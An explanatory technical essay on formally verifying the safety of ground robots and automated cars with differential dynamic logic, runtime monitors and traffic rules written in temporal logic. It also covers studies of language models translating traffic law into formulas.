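The sign := sets a value, and ∪ offers a choice between two branches. The robot can always take the first branch and brake, but the test "?safe" lets it take the second and accelerate only if the condition "safe" holds. The part in curly brackets describes the motion, in which position changes at rate v, speed at rate a, and the clock t at rate 1. The conditions after & prevent the robot from rolling backwards and end the cycle after at most ε seconds. The star repeats everything any number of times.

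The program does not specify which branch the robot takes when both are available. It therefore describes a family of controllers, from very cautious to very aggressive, and a single proof covers them all.

Differential dynamic logic has two operators for statements about such programs. [α]P means that P is true after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. The safety theorem for the robot is:

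(v = 0 ∧ x < w) → [robot] (x < w)

In English, if the robot starts at rest in front of the wall, it is still in front of the wall after every run of the program. This covers the whole journey, because a run may stop after any number of cycles and at any instant within a cycle.

### What the invariant does

The robot may go through any number of cycles, so nobody can check them one by one. The proof needs an invariant. "The robot has not hit the wall" is too weak, because a robot that is 1 cm from the wall and moving at 1 m/s satisfies it and will still crash. A stronger condition works:

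w − x > v² / (2b)

The right-hand side is the distance the robot needs to stop. The condition holds at the start, because a robot at rest needs no stopping distance. It also rules out a collision, because a stopping distance is never negative.

What remains is to show that every cycle preserves it. When the robot brakes, its distance from the wall and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount. When it accelerates for a full cycle, it travels εv + ½Aε², and its stopping distance grows by A/b times as much. The robot therefore needs room for both before it accelerates, which gives the condition "safe":

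w − x > v² / (2b) + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + εv)

For example, a slow indoor robot might move at 1 m/s, accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², and have a control cycle of 0.05 s. Its stopping distance is 0.50 m, and it may accelerate only if it has more than 0.60 m of free space.

### Robots among moving people

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended this argument to robots that steer along curves among moving obstacles. It modelled the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known 1997 method that considers only speeds from which the robot can stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle.

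Static safety, the simplest property they proved, means the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Passive safety means the robot touches nothing while it is moving, even if the obstacles move. As a formula, this is v ≠ 0 → distance > 0.

For passive safety, the proof assumes very little about people and other obstacles. They may move in any direction and turn or change speed instantly, as long as they never exceed a top speed V. In the worst case, a person walks straight at the robot for as long as it takes to stop, which is up to ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds. Multiplying this time by V and adding it to the earlier distance gives the condition for accelerating or choosing a new curve:

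distance > v² / (2b) + V v/b + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + ε(v + V))

If people walk at up to 1 m/s, the indoor robot needs 0.50 + 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.70 m of free space. Mitsch and colleagues give 0.61 m for this case, the same figure as for stationary obstacles. This seems to be a copying error, since they also calculate a maximum robot speed of 0.77 m/s with 1.25 m of free space.

They proved further versions for robots with imperfect sensors and brakes. The table applies each of these separately to the indoor robot.

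| What the robot must allow for | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacles only | 0.60 m |
| People walking at up to 1 m/s | 1.70 m |
| The same, with an error of up to 0.1 m in its own position | 1.80 m |
| The same, with an error of up to 0.1 m/s in its own speed | 1.92 m |
| The same, with brakes that may deliver only half their power | 3.30 m |

Passive safety makes robots slow in tight spaces. With 0.25 m of free space in a doorway, the indoor robot may drive at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but at only 0.12 m/s if people might walk towards it. A more powerful robot that accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², with a control cycle of 0.1 s, is not allowed to drive through the doorway if people move at up to 2 m/s.

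### Fault in the definition of safety

Mitsch and colleagues consider their robot safe if "no collision can ever happen where the robot is to blame". Each of their properties therefore includes a judgement about fault. Under passive safety, a stopped robot is never to blame, wherever it has stopped.

Suppose a porter pushes a hospital trolley at 1 m/s towards the indoor robot. The robot begins a new cycle with slightly more than 1.70 m between them, and in the worst case it stops directly in front of the trolley. If the porter needs half a second to react and can slow the trolley at 1 m/s², the trolley needs 1 m to stop, so it hits the robot. The robot counts as safe because it was stationary at the time, but most people would blame it or its designer.

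Passive friendly safety deals with this case by requiring the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well. This adds V²/(2bₒ) + τV to the required distance, where bₒ is the obstacle's braking deceleration and τ its reaction time. For the porter, the extra distance is 1 m, so the robot needs 2.70 m in total.

The proof uses both operators to show that after every run of the robot's program, at least one run of the obstacle's program brings the obstacle to a stop without a collision. The porter must be able to avoid the robot, but the theorem doesn't require him to do so. If he fails to brake, Mitsch and colleagues hold him responsible and still count the robot as safe. This seems fair to an alert porter, but much less fair to a toddler, or to a blind person who doesn't know the robot is there.

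Mitsch and colleagues also define passive orientation safety, for robots that cannot see all around them. Such a robot is responsible only for obstacles that were in view when it chose its current curve, so anything that hits it from behind is at fault. The robot must always be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose the curve. With a 90-degree field of view, the indoor robot may not take a curve with a radius below about 0.38 m at 1 m/s. They recommend this property for structured spaces such as roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is heading and what it can see.

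A theorem prover can't show which of these properties to choose. KeYmaera accepted the proofs of all four, although who is at fault in a given collision depends on which property is used.

### Proving that the robot arrives

A robot that never moves satisfies passive safety, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robots can reach their goals. In the simplest case, the robot drives along a straight line and must approach a goal region slowly enough to stop inside it. At an approach speed of 0.5 m/s, the indoor robot needs a goal region more than 15 cm long.

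The first theorem shows that no run overshoots the region and that at least one run reaches it, so the robot can reach its goal but might never get there. A second theorem covers a controller that may no longer brake or wait unnecessarily, and shows that every run ends inside the region by a deadline. If the region is 10 m away, the deadline has to be at least about 21 s.

At junctions, Mitsch and colleagues have to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because no controller could get the robot across if that vehicle parked in the middle.

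### The human work in a proof

KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps for the ground robots automatically. People supplied the rest, including the invariants that the proofs needed. Mitsch and colleagues report that most of the manual steps were simple arithmetic simplifications. Measured in hours, the human share of the work was probably larger than 15%, because finding the right invariant can take far longer than thousands of automatic steps.

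The models also include simplifications that make the proofs manageable. The robot and its obstacles are points, and engineers account for the robot's real shape by enlarging the obstacles. The robot keeps obstacles outside a square around itself instead of a circle, which makes the arithmetic easier but can require up to 41% more distance than necessary. For curved motion, the proof uses differential invariants, which are conditions that the motion preserves at every instant. Solving the equations of motion instead would introduce sines and cosines, which would make the arithmetic undecidable.

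### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in KeYmaera X

Passive safety is of little use on a motorway. A car that travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² would need at least 169 m of free space in every direction if other vehicles could turn towards it at the same speed. Proofs about cars therefore assume, as RSS does, that traffic keeps to lanes.

*Slow Down, Move Over*, by Megan Strauss and Stefan Mitsch, covers two cars in a single lane, driving either in the same direction or towards each other. For the same direction, the invariant is that the rear car is behind the front car and would stop behind it even if the rear car braked at only the minimum rate b and the front car at the maximum rate B.

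This invariant shows why the rear car's assumed braking has to be weaker than the front car's. When the cars collide, the gap is zero and the rear car is moving faster. If b is smaller than B, the rear car also needs more distance to stop, so it would stop beyond the front car, which contradicts the invariant. If b is larger than B, there may be no contradiction, and the cars can collide, as in the example from Koopman and colleagues. Strauss and Mitsch list "b is smaller than B" among the theorem's preconditions, where engineers can see it.

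When two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, both have to brake. With the parameters from Hasuo's example, they need a gap of 34 m if each is driving at 10 m/s.

Strauss and Mitsch used the ⟨α⟩ operator to prove that these distances are the shortest that guarantee safety for the given parameters. If the initial gap is any shorter, at least one run ends in a collision.

The arithmetic in these proofs is decidable, so a computer could in principle have completed it without help, but this would have taken far too long. Strauss and Mitsch had to break the problem into smaller parts with extra lemmas, such as one that extends the safe-distance condition from the full response time to every shorter time. The prover then completed the braking case automatically.

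The model leaves out sideways movement, so the theorem doesn't cover a car that cuts in from another lane. The invariants for a single lane don't extend easily to sideways movement, because a car can reverse its sideways direction without first stopping. The model also omits tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to handle.

### From the proof to a program

A hybrid program that leaves choices open can't run in a car. Strauss and Mitsch therefore replace each choice with a definite one, such as "accelerate at the maximum rate", and prove that the new program reaches only states that the original could reach. This step, called refinement, preserves the safety theorem. They then translate the program into Python and prove that the translation also preserves safety.

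This narrows but does not close the gap between a verified model and the software that runs. The translation proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact, so a tiny rounding error could make an unsafe distance look safe. Strauss and Mitsch suggest interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, as a remedy. Their refinement example is also a very simple controller that always chooses the most extreme acceleration, and they use the Python code for simulation and testing.

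### ModelPlex: checking the model while the robot drives

Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex to detect when the world departs from the model. It derives a runtime monitor from the verified hybrid program. In each control cycle, the monitor compares the latest measurements and commands with those from the previous cycle, and raises an alarm if no run of the program leads from the earlier state to the later one.

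Searching through all possible runs would be too slow in a moving robot, so ModelPlex uses the theorem prover beforehand to turn the question into a list of inequalities. For the ground robot, the monitor checks that the obstacle is no faster than V. It also checks that the controller has ordered full braking, kept a stationary robot still, or chosen a permitted acceleration with enough free space. The proof then covers a robot with an unverified route planner, provided that the monitor checks every command and the measurements are accurate.

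An alarm's usefulness depends on its cause. If the controller issues an unsafe acceleration command, the monitor can reject it before the robot carries it out. The invariant still holds, so braking is certain to work. In a simulation by Strauss and Mitsch, a faulty controller lets the rear car accelerate for one step too long. The monitor raises the alarm at that step, and braking then would have prevented the crash.

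The monitor's alarm may come too late if something outside the robot triggers it. Suppose a child runs at 3 m/s towards the indoor robot, which was designed for people who move at up to 1 m/s and has 1.70 m of free space. The monitor detects the excessive speed within one cycle, and the robot brakes. But the child reaches the robot less than half a second later, while the robot is still moving at about 0.7 m/s. Braking makes the collision milder, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Designers can avoid this only by choosing a higher speed bound V in advance, which makes the robot drive more slowly all the time.

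Strauss and Mitsch use simulated crashes in which no alarm is raised to find mistakes in models not yet proved safe. If the cars collide even though every step agrees with the model, the model itself permits the collision.

### Pulling over and reaching the roadside

Hasuo's research group in Tokyo developed another logic, differential Floyd–Hoare logic (dFHL), to prove that a car stays safe and also reaches its goal. It extends a classic method for proving computer programs correct. A statement in dFHL has the form:

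{P} α {Q} : S

If P is true at the start, then the program α terminates with Q true, and S is true throughout. P is the condition for starting a manoeuvre, such as a sufficient gap. Q means that the car has reached its goal, and S means that there is no collision. The original RSS rules guarantee only S, and the group calls this extension goal-aware RSS.

The group's main example is a car that has to pull over among other vehicles and stop at a chosen place. To do this, the car has to find a gap and change lanes as well as brake. The researchers split the manoeuvre into simpler parts, derived a rule for each, and combined the proofs.

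The proof for pulling over assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant speed, but real drivers often don't. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, therefore added a fallback, using two layers of the kind of supervisor that Hasuo recommends. The car follows the goal-aware rule while the others keep their speed. If one speeds up or slows down, the car switches to the original RSS rule, which keeps it from hitting the vehicle in front but does not guarantee that it will reach the roadside.

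Eberhart and colleagues proved a strong guarantee for when the speeds stay constant and a weaker one for when they change. This improves on a simple alarm because designers know in advance which guarantee still holds after an assumption fails. Under the weaker guarantee, a faulty car may still end up stopped in a traffic lane. Reaching the roadside is not always the right goal either. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

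### Turning across oncoming traffic

Junctions are harder to model because each vehicle can be in one of several phases, such as approaching, turning or waiting, and the number of combinations grows quickly. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) studies a car that turns right across the path of an oncoming car, as in Japan, where traffic drives on the left. The paper describes each vehicle separately and uses software to combine the descriptions.

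Once an engineer specifies how the car should respond to danger, the software also derives the safety condition, under which this response is certain to avoid a collision. This automates much of the work that people did in the earlier proofs. In experiments, Haydon and colleagues found that the condition prevented collisions without being overly conservative.

Haydon and colleagues also explain why a junction needs its own rule. When other researchers tested the autopilot of the driving simulator CARLA with a published library of RSS rules as a safeguard, the autopilot still behaved dangerously at a junction. They say this was because the library used what was essentially the rule for two cars in a single lane.

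The junction theorem holds only if all vehicles comply with the RSS rules. Haydon and colleagues consider this realistic, because regulators can impose the rules as standards and a supervisor can enforce them inside an automated car. They expect only common sense from pedestrians, such as not jumping onto a motorway. The assumption is reasonable for automated cars with a working supervisor, but human drivers have no such device. If the oncoming driver breaks the rules, the theorem guarantees nothing about the turn, even if the automated car complies.

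## German traffic rules written in metric temporal logic

A car can avoid every collision and still break the law, for example by overtaking on the wrong side or reversing along a motorway. The collision proofs for robots and cars do not cover these violations, because they start from physics and from rules that engineers proposed. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich started from the law instead. They translated nine German motorway rules into metric temporal logic (MTL) and checked eight of them against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

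One of their aims was to protect manufacturers from liability claims. They argue that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, whereas an automated car records the traffic around it and can apply a precise rule. This is probably only part of the explanation. Imprecise terms also let courts deal with situations that the legislature did not foresee, which they will still need to do even with better recordings.

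### Four steps from statute to formula

The researchers first collect the law on a situation, mainly from Germany's Road Traffic Regulation (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, StVO), which puts the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into national law. They also use court decisions, advice from lawyers and a legal commentary that explains how courts have applied each section of the StVO.

In the second step, they rewrite the rule as an ordinary sentence that states when it applies and what the car must do. One section of the StVO can produce several such sentences. For example, § 4(1) covers both the distance to the vehicle ahead and when a driver may brake. Lawyers can check the rule at this stage without knowing formal logic.

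In the third step, the researchers define the predicates. For example, one vehicle is "in front of" another if its rear bumper is further along the lane than the other's front bumper. In the last step, they combine the predicates into an MTL formula that matches the sentence from the second step.

### The safe-distance rule

Under § 4(1), a driver must "as a rule" stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. With shortened names and the time limit filled in, the formula for this rule is:

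G (same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0,3] (cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in) → safe distance)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and G means "always". O ("once") means that something was true at some moment within the given interval, here the last three seconds. P ("previously") means that something was true at the moment before.

The predicate "cut-in" is true while the other vehicle is partly in the ego vehicle's lane, partly in another, and pointing towards the ego vehicle's lane. The expression "cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in" is therefore true only at the moment the cut-in begins. The whole formula means that, at all times, if another vehicle is in front in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds, the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance from it. Apart from the exemption for recent cut-ins, nothing in the formula corresponds to the words "as a rule".

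The safe distance is:

v² / (2 × 10) − vf² / (2 × 10.5) + 0.3 v

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed and vf the speed of the vehicle in front. In the formula, the ego vehicle is assumed to react within 0.3 s and brake at 10 m/s², while the front vehicle brakes at up to 10.5 m/s². As in RSS, the front vehicle can brake harder than the ego vehicle, but Maierhofer and colleagues chose values that allow very short gaps. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, a gap of 11 m is enough, compared with 70 m in the RSS example and 60 m under the two-second rule.

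Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when a car doing a steady 28 m/s begins to cut in 15 m ahead. One second later, the ego vehicle starts to brake gently.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed (m/s) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 |
| Gap (m) | – | 15.0 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Safe distance (m) | – | 16.7 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 7.2 |
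| Cut-in began in the last 3 s | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

At 0 s the other car is still in the next lane, so the rule does not apply. From 1 s to 3 s the gap is too short, but the exemption covers the ego vehicle. The gap is long enough by the time the exemption ends, just after 4 s, so the formula is true of the whole trace. If the ego vehicle had stayed at 30 m/s, the gap would have shrunk to 7 m by 5 s and the formula would be false.

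The formula requires nothing of the ego vehicle during the three seconds, so the vehicle could even accelerate towards the other car as long as it restored the gap in time. RSS is stricter here because it requires a response as soon as the distance becomes unsafe.

### How vague phrases became numbers

The StVO forbids drivers to travel so slowly "without good reason" that they impede the flow of traffic. In the formula, a vehicle impedes the flow if it drives at least 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the highest speed available to it. The only good reasons in the formula are a slow vehicle ahead in the same lane and anything that lowers that highest speed, such as a short view of the road. The law also accepts a damaged tyre as a good reason to drive slowly to the next exit, but the formula does not include it.

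The value of 15 m/s is also generous. On a stretch without a speed limit, where the formula assumes a normal speed of 132 km/h, a car has to drive faster than 78 km/h. Lorries have a limit of 80 km/h in the model, so they only have to exceed 26 km/h. A lorry driving at 30 km/h on an empty motorway would satisfy the formula, but a judge would probably not accept that speed.

"Abrupt" braking means decelerating by more than 2 m/s² on an empty lane, or braking more than 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead. The ego vehicle may brake abruptly only if it is already too close to the vehicle ahead. The predicate considers only vehicles, so it classifies braking hard for a deer on an empty road as unnecessary.

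Drivers on German motorways may normally not pass on the right, but in dense traffic they may do so at only a "slightly higher speed" than the vehicles on their left. The formula defines this as less than 20 km/h faster. The exception applies if at least three vehicles ahead of the one being passed, in its lane, are driving at no more than 60 km/h.

Maierhofer and colleagues call all these values "user-defined". They give no source for the individual numbers, though some may come from the legal commentary they cite.

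In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote a second set of German rules, for dual carriageways, in linear temporal logic (LTL). The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle being overtaken, and German case law had set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for those too. For the rule against impeding traffic, they discuss comparing a car's speed with the average speed of the surrounding traffic instead of the speed limit. A car at 70 km/h in a column of equally slow cars would pass that test, but it might fail if everyone else were doing 130 km/h.

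### How often human drivers broke the rules

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the formulas on the HighD recordings of German motorways. Each recording of a vehicle lasts several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.1% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 22.1% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 5.1% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.8% |
| Do not impede the flow | 0.2% |
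| Do not stop | 0% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 0% |
| Form an emergency lane in congestion | 0% |
| At least one of these | 63.4% |

They left out the ninth rule because the recordings contain no slip roads. The rule forbids drivers from moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join it from a slip road.

The speeding figure mostly reflects how people drove, since posted limits are exact numbers. The distance figure is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the numbers behind it. Their reaction time of 0.3 s suits a computer. One second is more realistic for a person and would raise the required gap at 30 m/s from 11 m to 32 m, so more drivers would have failed. On the other hand, drivers break the rule even if they are too close for only a moment. A car doing 36 m/s that pulls out to overtake when it is 45 m behind a lorry doing 22 m/s has already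 broken it, because the formula requires 53 m. Many drivers overtake like this, and a police officer would probably not stop them for it.

The violation rates for the individual rules add up to less than two percentage points more than the share of vehicles that broke at least one rule. If all these percentages refer to the same vehicles, hardly any vehicle broke more than one rule, possibly because a driver stuck close behind a slower vehicle cannot speed.

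The three zeros are weak evidence that the formulas are correct, because nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or met congestion. They show only that the formulas raised no false alarms, which would also be true of a formula that could never be false.

Esterle and colleagues used recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China to measure how much of the time drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead. With a reaction time of one second, the share was about 8% for German drivers and about 4% for Chinese drivers. These figures are not comparable with the 37%, which is a share of vehicles. The method of counting matters a lot, since roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind, yet violations of this rule were negligible as a share of the whole recording time.

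The Chinese drivers were judged by German rules, so their results do not show how well they obey Chinese law. More than 2% of them broke the rule for zipper merging, compared with about 1% of drivers in Germany. This rule requires vehicles from two lanes to take turns where one lane ends.

Esterle and colleagues also used the recordings to find mistakes in their predicates, and suggest that a violation rate close to 100% would probably mean the formula is wrong. This is a sensible test for gross errors, provided that engineers do not keep adjusting a rule until most drivers comply with it.

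### Junctions

In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the method to intersections. Right-of-way mistakes caused 17.6% of German car accidents in 2019, slightly more than following too closely did. They note that RSS, which also has right-of-way rules, has no legal basis because it is not derived from national law.

In the formalised rules, each traffic sign has a priority number for each direction of travel. A vehicle going straight on along a priority road has the number 5, one at a junction without signs has 3, one at a give-way sign has 2, and one at a stop sign has 1. The vehicle with the higher number has right of way. If the numbers are equal, the vehicle from the right goes first.

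A driver without priority must not "endanger" the other vehicle. In the formula, the ego vehicle endangers another in any of these cases:

- It makes the other vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 m.
- It is still in the area where their paths cross one second before the other vehicle enters.
- It enters that area less than half a second after the other vehicle has left.

The formula for stop signs requires the car to stand still for three seconds within 1 m of the line. The legal text, in the researchers' translation, requires the driver to stop and give way but sets no minimum time. A driver who stops for two seconds and then sets off safely therefore violates the formula but apparently not the law.

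About 10% of the vehicles recorded at two German junctions broke the stop-sign rule. Most vehicles there never passed a stop sign, so the rate among those that did must have been much higher. Some drivers rolled over the line, and others stopped on it or just beyond it. Almost all vehicles obeyed the rules on priority and turning left. About 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, but these were simulated vehicles that behaved partly at random, so the figure doesn't measure how often human drivers break it.

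The 2022 rules leave out pedestrians and cyclists, who are the most easily hurt at junctions, as well as buses and signals from police officers. They also assume that the ego vehicle has a clear view of the whole junction.

### What LTL, MTL and Isabelle/HOL can express

LTL is enough for rules about the order of events. Esterle and colleagues express passing on the right as a sequence in which the car is behind another vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it. Their zipper-merge rule compares the order of three vehicles before and after the merging point.

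An engineer using linear temporal logic would have to count time steps to express the three seconds after a cut-in or at a stop sign. At ten readings a second, this would take a chain of 30 "next" operators, and a sensor with a different rate would need a new formula. Metric temporal logic avoids this because its formulas can include time limits directly. In these studies, however, both logics show only whether a rule is satisfied, while signal temporal logic would also show by how much.

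LTL and MTL formulas do not show that the distance they require prevents a collision. To prove this, Albert Rizaldi, Matthias Althoff and colleagues used Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover for higher-order logic, which can express statements about all functions of a certain kind, such as every possible speed profile of a braking car. According to Esterle and colleagues, Rizaldi's group began in 2015 with parts of the Vienna Convention and later proved that its definition of safe distance is correct. In 2017 the group used this definition in an LTL rule for overtaking. Like the proofs in KeYmaera, the group's proof depends on the assumed braking and reaction time.

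The Munich group defines predicates such as "safe distance" in higher-order logic, which can handle sets of vehicles and arithmetic, and then uses MTL to specify when they must be true. The road geometry is part of the predicates and does not appear in the MTL formulas. Some researchers use spatial logics to write it into the formulas directly.

Whichever logic is used, the terms in a traffic rule still have to be defined, and overtaking has been defined in different ways. Rizaldi and colleagues defined it as changing lanes, passing a vehicle and returning to the original lane. Esterle and colleagues followed a 1968 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held that passing is enough. A driver who passes ten cars and stays in the left lane has overtaken none of them under the first definition and all ten under the second.

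### Writing exceptions into formulas

Esterle and colleagues split each traffic rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. They add each of the law's many exceptions to the premise with "not" in front of it. For example, their rule against passing on the right does not apply to vehicles in acceleration lanes, in lanes that diverge from the road, or in dense traffic. It also does not apply in built-up areas, unless the road is a motorway.

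This last exception has an exception of its own, so the premise must contain "(not built-up or motorway)" with the brackets. Without them, the premise would normally be read as true on every motorway. The exceptions for dense traffic and acceleration lanes would then no longer apply there, even though the formula would still be grammatically correct.

The Munich group writes some exceptions into the conclusion instead, joined by "or". Logically, this makes no difference. With A for the situation, C for the duty and E for the exception, these two formulas are equivalent:

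(A ∧ ¬E) → C

A → (C ∨ E)

Both forms release the driver from a duty, so they don't work when the exception imposes a different one. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2023), give the example of a car at a red light with an ambulance behind it. Normally the car must wait at the stop line, but German law lets it cross to make way. Under their formula, a car at a red light must either stand at the line, or have a priority vehicle behind it and cross.

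A car that stays put and blocks the ambulance satisfies the first option, so the formula is true. But Manas and Paschke count this as a violation, because the car has to give way. They would need a separate rule requiring the car to clear the path whenever a priority vehicle is behind it, or a condition that removes the first option in that case. Their formula also does not check whether the ambulance has its siren or blue light on, though they mention that this check might be needed.

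Sometimes the law does not specify which rule is the exception. Traffic on a motorway has right of way over joining vehicles, but under the zipper rule it has to let them in one by one. Esterle and colleagues point out that the StVO does not list zipper merging as an exception to right of way, so the two rules contradict each other. German courts often divide the blame when drivers collide in this situation. Engineers can rank conflicting rules by importance, but they then have to decide a question the legislature left open.

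### Language models as translators

Writing these formulas by hand requires expertise in both law and logic. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) tested whether large language models could produce a first draft. They collected 50 traffic rules with matching MTL formulas. Each model received two worked examples, a template of permitted operators and a list of predicates. In one version of the test, the examples also included step-by-step reasoning. Software checked the grammar of the answers, and the researchers took the most common result of five attempts.

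| Model | Correct with step-by-step reasoning | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| StarCoder | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| Falcon-7b | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Bloomz | 22.9% | 10.4% |
| nl2ltl (older translation tool) | – | 29.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 48 rules, presumably the 50 minus the two examples, in which case GPT-4 translated 35 correctly and 13 incorrectly. The older tool did worse than GPT-4 even though it had the easier task of producing LTL formulas without time limits. All these models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

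None of GPT-4's formulas broke the grammar of MTL. Most of its mistakes were wrong logical connectives, such as "and" in place of "or", and wrong predicates were the next most common. These errors are serious. For example, the formula for a rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs "or", because no car is at both at once and a formula with "and" would never apply.

The formulas used as correct answers also have problems. The StVO requires drivers to choose a speed at which they always have control of the car. Manas and colleagues consider this too vague and describe replacing such phrases with concrete terms, here a speed below the maximum limit. A driver going just under the 100 km/h limit on an icy road can then satisfy the formula while clearly breaking the law.

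Another of their formulas requires a car at a junction to give way to crossing pedestrians and to cyclists on its left, unless the car faces traffic sign 205. Sign 205 is the German give-way sign, so the formula lifts the duty to give way where the sign requires drivers to do so. Another rule might still impose the duty, but a model that reproduced this formula exactly would be marked fully correct.

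### Finding the right law for 5,897 Chinese traffic scenes

A translator also has to know which provisions apply to the scene in front of the car. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) focused on this problem in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions. They then built a tree of 227 labels for traffic scenes, such as "T-intersection" or "work zone", and recorded by hand which labels belong to each provision.

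They then trained a small adapter for each label, a string of 20 learned tokens that helps the language model detect whether a provision involves that label. For a given scene, their software retrieves every provision whose labels are all present in the scene. The language model then sorts what these provisions say into things the car must do and things it must not do. The output is ordinary text, so an engineer would still have to turn it into formulas.

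Errors in the labels can make the software miss a provision or apply it too widely. If a provision about solid lane markings is wrongly labelled "intersection", the software will not find it on an open road. The software will apply a provision about work zones almost everywhere if the label "work zone" is missing.

All the methods used Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. Their F1 scores combine the share of a method's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. The abstract reports improvements of 29.1%, 36.9% and 38.2% over the best alternative. The paper calls the last two "relative gains", but its results show that all three are differences in percentage points.

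| Task | Best alternative | New method | Difference in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching provisions to labels | 0.513 | 0.804 | 29.1 | 57% |
| Things the car must do | 0.364 | 0.733 | 36.9 | 101% |
| Things the car must not do | 0.390 | 0.772 | 38.2 | 98% |

The relative gains are thus larger than the paper claims. The best alternative in the first two tasks was a method that looks up relevant passages before it answers, and in the third it was a more elaborate version of that method. Without any help, the model found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it chose were correct. When a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" because these usually occur together. After fine-tuning on the annotated provisions, the model chose few wrong labels but found only 39% of the correct ones.

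For the second and third tasks, the 5,897 scenes reduced to 896 different combinations of labels, and Jian and colleagues wrote reference answers for these combinations by hand. The scores in the table measure how many words the model's answer shares with the reference. A score can be high even if a decisive word is wrong, such as "after" instead of "before" the stop line, so the 0.733 does not mean that 73% of the requirements were legally correct.

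### Monitoring legal compliance in the car

Some formulas are suitable only for recordings. In the Munich rule about slip roads, the ego vehicle must not move to the right if a vehicle ahead on the slip road will eventually join the motorway. A recording shows whether that vehicle joined, but a moving car has to predict it. The exemption after a cut-in is easier to check while driving because it depends only on the past.

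Evaluating the rules can also take too long. The monitor that Manas and Paschke built needed 2.7 seconds on average to evaluate a rule, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 40 m. They suggest running the monitor only when something triggers it, such as an ambulance or a pedestrian.

In 2024, Wenhao Yu and colleagues published *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* in *Nature Communications*. Jian and colleagues class both it and the Munich rules as temporal-logic approaches, which they say depend on experts to write each rule and update it when the law changes.

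One monitor runs on a computer in the boot of the car. Its developers tested it at a national competition in China on 20 automated driving systems from research institutions. The cars drove on real roads while software added virtual vehicles and pedestrians to what the systems perceived. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and 17 of the 20 crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed all the monitor's results.

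The organisers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates do not describe everyday driving, but they do suggest a common weakness. Jian and colleagues think many systems treat other road users as objects to avoid and do not represent who has priority.

### Why a well-formed formula can misstate the law

Software can detect a missing bracket, but it cannot check whether a formula matches the statute. Formulas that experts write by hand sometimes fail to match it too. The StVO requires drivers to return to the right-hand side "as soon as possible" after overtaking. Esterle and colleagues deliberately relaxed this rule so that it only forbids returning before there is a safe gap. A driver who never returns therefore satisfies their version.

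The 2020 Munich paper appears to contain a slip in its definition of unnecessary braking. Under the printed definition, a car brakes unnecessarily whenever the statement "if the car is slowing down, then it is slowing too sharply for the situation" is true. An if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a car driving at a constant speed would count as braking unnecessarily. The definition needs "and" instead of "if ... then". About 95% of the recorded vehicles passed this rule, so the researchers' software presumably used the correct version.

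Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, call the question of whether digital rules preserve the law's original intent "significant and unresolved". They propose combining model checking with equivalence verification, which tests whether two versions of a rule always give the same verdict. Comparing the printed definition of unnecessary braking with a second, independently written one would quickly have revealed the slip. But this comparison can't detect a misreading of the law that both versions share.

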